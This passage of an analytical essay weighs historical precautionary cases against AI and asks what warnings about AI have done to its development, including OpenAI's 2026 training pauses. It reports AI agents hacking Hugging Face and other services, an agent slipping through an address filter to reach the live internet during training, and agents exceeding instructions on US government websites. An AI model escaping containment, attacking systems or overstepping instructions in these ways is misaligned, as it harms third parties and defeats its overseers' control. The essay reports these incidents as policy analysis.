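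The main dispute is whether Golden Rice was ready. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that farmers could have started using it in 2002 and that it lacked only approval. Their method can therefore estimate the cost of a delay, but it can't show that opposition caused the delay. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the journalist Tom Philpott have argued that the rice had technical problems.

There is good evidence that technical problems delayed golden rice. The least potent form contains 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and the best later lines about 35. Greenpeace complained in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of the rice a day. If that was true of the weakest form, the best lines would cut the amount to about 140 grams, so breeders needed time to fix a real defect. Later, field trials in the Philippines gave disappointing yields, and in 2017 Indian scientists reported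 that breeding one version into a popular local variety stunted the plants.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that they took the 2002 date from experienced breeders and that regulation caused much of the later trouble. Because regulators approve each insertion of new genes separately, at great expense, developers chose one insertion and bred it into local varieties, when they could have tested many at once and dropped the bad ones.

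This is plausible, and it means technical problems and regulation aren't entirely separate causes. But the 2002 date still looks too early. Farmers take up new seed gradually, so if the rice would have been ready in 2007, more than half of the estimated loss disappears.

Critics also say that vitamin supplements and fortified food make golden rice unnecessary. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that these have been available for many years without solving vitamin A deficiency in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and that golden rice would be a cheap addition. The Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after opponents sued. By then, opposition accounted for much more of the delay than breeding did.

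### Three cases where people acted early

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared. American regulators approved insulin from genetically engineered bacteria in 1982, so the pause can't have held the field back for long.

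No disaster followed, either because the precautions worked or because the danger was never serious. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. Other critics complain that the scientists mostly set their own rules and left biological weapons off the agenda. The pause was easy to arrange because few laboratories could do the experiments and hardly anyone had a product to sell.

The limits on ozone-destroying chemicals are the strongest case for acting early. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were causing the hole. At first the treaty only required countries to halve their use of the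 main CFCs, and governments tightened it as the evidence improved. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

Hardly anyone disputes that limits on CFCs helped protect the ozone layer. Historians disagree about how much credit belongs to the warning and how much to convenient substitutes. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted limits for years, then supported them once it expected to sell the replacements. Some of those replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them.

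The year 2000 problem arose because many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 to $600 billion on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January. Skeptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Both could be right, since some repairs may have been essential and many others wasteful. A few errors got through, and one caused a hospital computer in northern England to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

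Nobody stopped using computers while engineers fixed them, so this case supports a larger safety budget more than a slowdown.

### How AI compares

| Case | Could people undo the worst harm? | Evidence when they decided | Substitute | Who paid for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear power | Partly, over decades | Two severe accidents abroad | Mostly coal, which was deadlier | People who breathed the pollution |
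| Golden rice | Mostly, since farmers could stop planting it | Little sign of harm from modified crops | Supplements and fortified food | Poor children |
| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps not, if a new germ spread | Mostly theory | Other experiments | Researchers |
| Ozone | Slowly, over decades | Chemistry, then the ozone hole | Other chemicals | Manufacturers and customers |
| Year 2000 problem | Mostly | A fault engineers could reproduce | Repaired software | Owners of computers |
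| Advanced AI | No, if people die out or lose control for good | Incidents with AI agents, but no catastrophe | Existing models and narrow systems | People waiting for cures, and AI companies |

The worst outcome of AI would be harder to undo than that of any other case in the table, though recombinant DNA comes closest. This is a reason to accept more caution with AI than made sense for golden rice, whose growers could have gone back to ordinary seed.

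The evidence on AI is better than what the biologists had in 1974, because researchers have watched AI agents attack targets that nobody chose. But it is much weaker than the evidence for the year 2000 problem, because an engineer could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, while no one can safely run a comparable test on a superintelligence.

The effect of caution seems to have depended largely on what people used instead. Replacing CFCs worked well because the alternatives did the same job with less harm, while Germany's replacement of nuclear power with coal killed people. A slowdown in AI could resemble either case. If hospitals keep using existing models while researchers make the next ones safer, it would be closer to replacing CFCs. But if careful companies slow down and careless ones take the lead, switching to the careless companies' models would be more like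 Germany's switch to coal.

People who bear the consequences of their own caution have a reason to keep it short. The biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 resumed them within a couple of years. Most opponents of golden rice didn't have children at risk of going blind, and the delay has lasted more than two decades. AI companies that slow down lose some revenue, but patients who need treatments that AI might help develop could lose far more, and they have as little say as the people a reckless company endangers.

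### Choosing cases by how they ended

Both sides tend to choose their examples once they know the outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that people give 100 warnings about new technologies, 20 of them are correct, and society acts on 10 of the correct warnings and 40 of the wrong ones.

| | Warning was right | Warning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People acted | 10 disasters avoided | 40 needless costs |
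| People ignored it | 10 disasters | 40 harmless technologies |

A critic of warnings can tell 80 true stories, and a supporter can tell 20. Each could fill a book without lying, but readers of either book wouldn't learn what share of warnings are right. The ten avoided disasters are also hard to distinguish from the 40 needless precautions, because nothing terrible happened in any of the 50 cases. This is why people still argue about the year 2000 problem.

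Whether to act on warnings depends on how much harm the disaster and the precaution would each do, as well as on how often warnings are right. If one warning in five is right, acting on all of them is worthwhile whenever a disaster would do more than five times as much harm as the precaution that prevents it. For a danger like extinction, that allows very burdensome precautions, as long as they work.

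Lists of overblown fears also tend to leave out thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. The United States had at most a few dozen cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. At the time, she looked like an official holding up a useful medicine. Lists of vindicated warnings tend to leave out the American swine flu campaign of 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

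A fairer test would record warnings when people make them and check years later whether they were right. Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues ran a more limited study in 2007, reviewing 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms about health or the environment. They judged only four to be false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists hadn't settled the question. This suggests that people exaggerate how often warnings are false, but because the reviewers started from the critics' own list, we can't infer how often warnings in general are right.

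## What have the warnings done to AI development so far?

There is little evidence that the warnings have slowed AI development. Since the 2023 letter, companies have trained larger models, raised far more money and made faster progress than before. The clearest slowdowns are two pauses at OpenAI in August and September 2026, which lasted less than four weeks in total and followed failures of the company's own security. The warnings may even have sped up AI development in the early years, because they contributed to the founding of some of the companies that now lead the field.

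### After the 2023 letter

No leading laboratory announced the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 letter. In April, Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google announced in May that it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

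Training runs kept growing. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained at roughly GPT-4's scale or above. Investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023, when the letter came out. By late September 2026, the company was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same document that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

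Measured progress also sped up. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-4 managed tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed about 14.5 hours in February 2026, a doubling every four and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, while the models of 2024 and 2025 suggested a doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold a year.

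Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools.

The most dramatic figure is METR's November 2026 estimate, by Cotra and Denain, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. There are two reasons not to take this as a sevenfold acceleration of AI in general:

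- **OpenAI may have been catching up.** A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once.
- **Other measures don't show the same jump.** Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, have no matching break in their trends. METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, but they call this a hypothesis.

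Neither point gives much support to the claim that warnings stifled AI. OpenAI's pretraining stalled in the years after the letter, but gw attributes this to technical trouble, and the company kept improving its models through reinforcement learning. METR's wider tests, published that same month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also point to fast progress on the abilities that matter for AI research.

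Still, fast progress doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect, because progress might have been even faster without them. At a 10% faster pace, models would have gone from 4-minute tasks to 14.5-hour ones in about 32 months instead of 35, a difference too small for anyone to pick out from the trend. The record shows that the warnings didn't stop AI development, but they could have delayed it by a few months.

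### OpenAI's two pauses

When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they also got into four other services that OpenAI didn't name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini describes the training pause that followed as the first time the company had halted any AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI gave its own account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the break-in, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the test environments and tried to break into them. Its largest planned reinforcement learning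 run was still on hold when it published the account.

The second pause followed a smaller escape on 20 September. An agent in an OpenAI training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up, and it reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the structured argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to all its most capable models.

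| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that a new model was a serious hacking risk | Agent that reached the internet during training |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| How long | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 11 days |
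| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Work on less capable models |

The 11-day figure comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October. The full halt may have been shorter. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on it hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. In these incidents, its agents exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

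Together the pauses covered at most 25 days, or 7% of the year, and much of the company's research continued. If they had delayed all of AI's benefits by the full 25 days, and AI would prevent half of all deaths, then by the earlier arithmetic about 2 million more people would die. The pauses would be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.025 percentage points. The real delay was probably far shorter, since companies can make up most of the time lost to a partial pause.

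The safeguards that came with the pauses may cost more over time than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass this cost on to customers.

### Did warnings or incidents cause the pauses?

Incidents set off both pauses. Years of earlier warnings, including some inside OpenAI, had not produced one. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

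But the August pause had another cause, and the warnings played a part in it. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that this internal policy committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, to deal with dangers that no model yet posed. So people who worried in advance helped create the rule that OpenAI's measurement of Astra later triggered. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

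A company that had never heard of existential risk would probably also shut down a system that had broken into somebody else's computers. Such a company seems less likely to hold back its largest training run until it had more evidence that the model was aligned, as OpenAI said it was doing, so that part of the slowdown looks more like a result of the warnings.

Incidents alone weren't always enough to make companies slow down either. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed autonomous hacks, although only OpenAI's model had escaped from a closed test. Anthropic, the company most closely associated with the warnings, said in August that it didn't need to slow down. Less than four weeks later, Amodei published his essay in favor of slowing down.

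Outside pressure may also have mattered. After the July hack, several leading safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate on pacing, and Forlini points out that OpenAI's announcement echoed the word "pacing". By September, lawmakers were also pressing the companies to slow down. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these influenced its executives.

The debate about pacing has also made companies less secretive. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures after saying that laboratories rarely share such data.

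### What the laws restrict

The warnings have led to some laws, but none of the main measures in California, the European Union or Washington requires companies to get permission before training a model.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts in practice |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Would have barred the release of very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and required a way to shut them down |
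| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks; the European Commission can test models, limit their sale and impose fines |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Nothing that a court can enforce |

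SB 1047 is the only one of these that came close to what critics fear. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it focused on a model's size instead of how risky its use was. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. TensorFeed describes the new law as deliberately narrow, with its heaviest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year.

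The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company subject to it. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for one with $20 billion in revenue. If any existing law slows a large developer down, it will probably be the European one, but the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

The biggest companies were already doing much of what these laws require. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with the legal requirements in mind, and it partly overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework. This suggests that the laws add only a modest burden for OpenAI, though it also means they may not have changed its behavior much. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much either law has delayed a model.

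The US government has changed course more than once. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. On 29 September 2026, he got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord he called "morally binding". The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by their boards.

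That same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Trump had also just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI's dangers. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so his concessions to the warnings have so far not included slowing AI development.

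### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Some people argue that the warnings instead drew founders and money to AGI by describing how powerful it would be. The best evidence comes from the founders. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took it seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

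Altman was teasing a critic, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. But other evidence supports what he said about DeepMind. Hassabis has said that he and his co-founder Shane Legg went to the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference to meet Peter Thiel, an investor who helped fund the institute and then became DeepMind's first major backer. Legg himself called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview.

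OpenAI's founders were trying to keep AGI out of the wrong hands. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk has said he helped start OpenAI because Google's co-founder Larry Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. The warnings therefore helped create two of Google's main competitors. Google's own strength in AI comes partly from DeepMind, which it bought in 2014.

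Nobody has measured how much sooner AI arrived because of the warnings, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Hinton's group in Toronto built the neural network that convinced most researchers of the method's promise in 2012, and Google researchers introduced the design behind today's language models in 2017. Neither group was responding to warnings about superintelligence. Hassabis and Legg might also have found another investor for DeepMind. On the other hand, OpenAI did more than anyone to show that scaling up language models works, and its release of ChatGPT set off a race. Hassabis said in 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer.

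Even if the warnings sped up AI development, they also created most of the safety field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they increased the number of capability researchers from 10,000 to 20,000 and the number of safety researchers from 100 to 1,000. As in the earlier model, crossing the dangerous threshold takes 80,000 researcher-years of capability work.

| | Without the warnings | With the warnings |
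|---|---|---|
| Years to the threshold | 8 | 4 |
| Safety research done by then (researcher-years) | 800 | 4,000 |
| The same, plus preparation that only needs time | 8,800 | 8,000 |

The last row assumes that adapting laws and institutions adds as much preparation each year as 1,000 safety researchers do. On these figures, the warnings produced five times as much safety research but slightly less preparation overall, because society had four fewer years to adapt. Someone who expects researchers to solve the problem should be glad of the warnings, while someone who puts more trust in laws and institutions has a reason to regret them.

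The warnings may also have made AI more attractive to governments. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spent years using that term to warn of a danger, but Trump uses it for a race he thinks America should win. He already wanted American dominance in AI for other reasons, so the order is weak evidence that the warnings drew him to the technology.

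### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

Another criticism, from people who want more regulation of AI, is that public attention is limited, so headlines about extinction leave less concern for problems such as biased hiring software. Timnit Gebru, who studies bias in AI systems, and three co-authors responded to the 2023 letter by accusing its signers of ignoring the harm that AI was already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing discrimination. A *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint that June.

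*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or emphasized its benefits, and then said how much various dangers worried them.

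The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. If the headlines had substantially distracted people from present harms, a sample that large would almost certainly have shown it.

The study is good evidence against the idea that one fear pushes out another, but it measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. Gebru and her co-authors were at least as concerned about what politicians, journalists and funders do over several years, and it is harder for a committee to hold hearings on two issues at once than for a person to worry about both.

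California is a small test of the charge that warnings about catastrophe distract from AI's present harms. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, when catastrophic risk dominated the state's debate about AI, Governor Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several against deepfakes. The legislature evidently had time for both subjects. It might have passed even more bills without SB 1047, but this case doesn't obviously support the charge. Nobody seems to have checked newspapers, research grants or parliamentary time in the same way.

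### Public fear and researchers' careers

The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. The 2023 letter and the extinction statement both came out between those surveys, but most people also first encountered ChatGPT in that period, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the warnings. The figure then stayed about the same and was 50% in 2025.

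Concern hasn't kept people from using AI. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. If fear were holding the technology back by driving customers away, usage figures are one of the first places the effect would appear.

The warnings have almost certainly affected some careers, since few people would work on preventing an AI catastrophe if nobody had told them one was possible. McAleese counted about 400 people working full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Even if all 700 newcomers would otherwise have joined a capability field of 20,000, their absence would have made that field only 3.5% smaller. Some of them would have become lawyers or physicists instead, so the actual loss is smaller.

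The warnings also led some worried researchers to join OpenAI or Anthropic because they wanted to be where the most capable models were, and a number of them ended up improving those models. Nobody has counted how many did, and nobody appears to have tested Huang's claim that frightening predictions put young people off college. Researchers could learn something about both by asking students and new employees what they had planned to do before hearing the warnings, although people aren't always reliable about why they chose a career.
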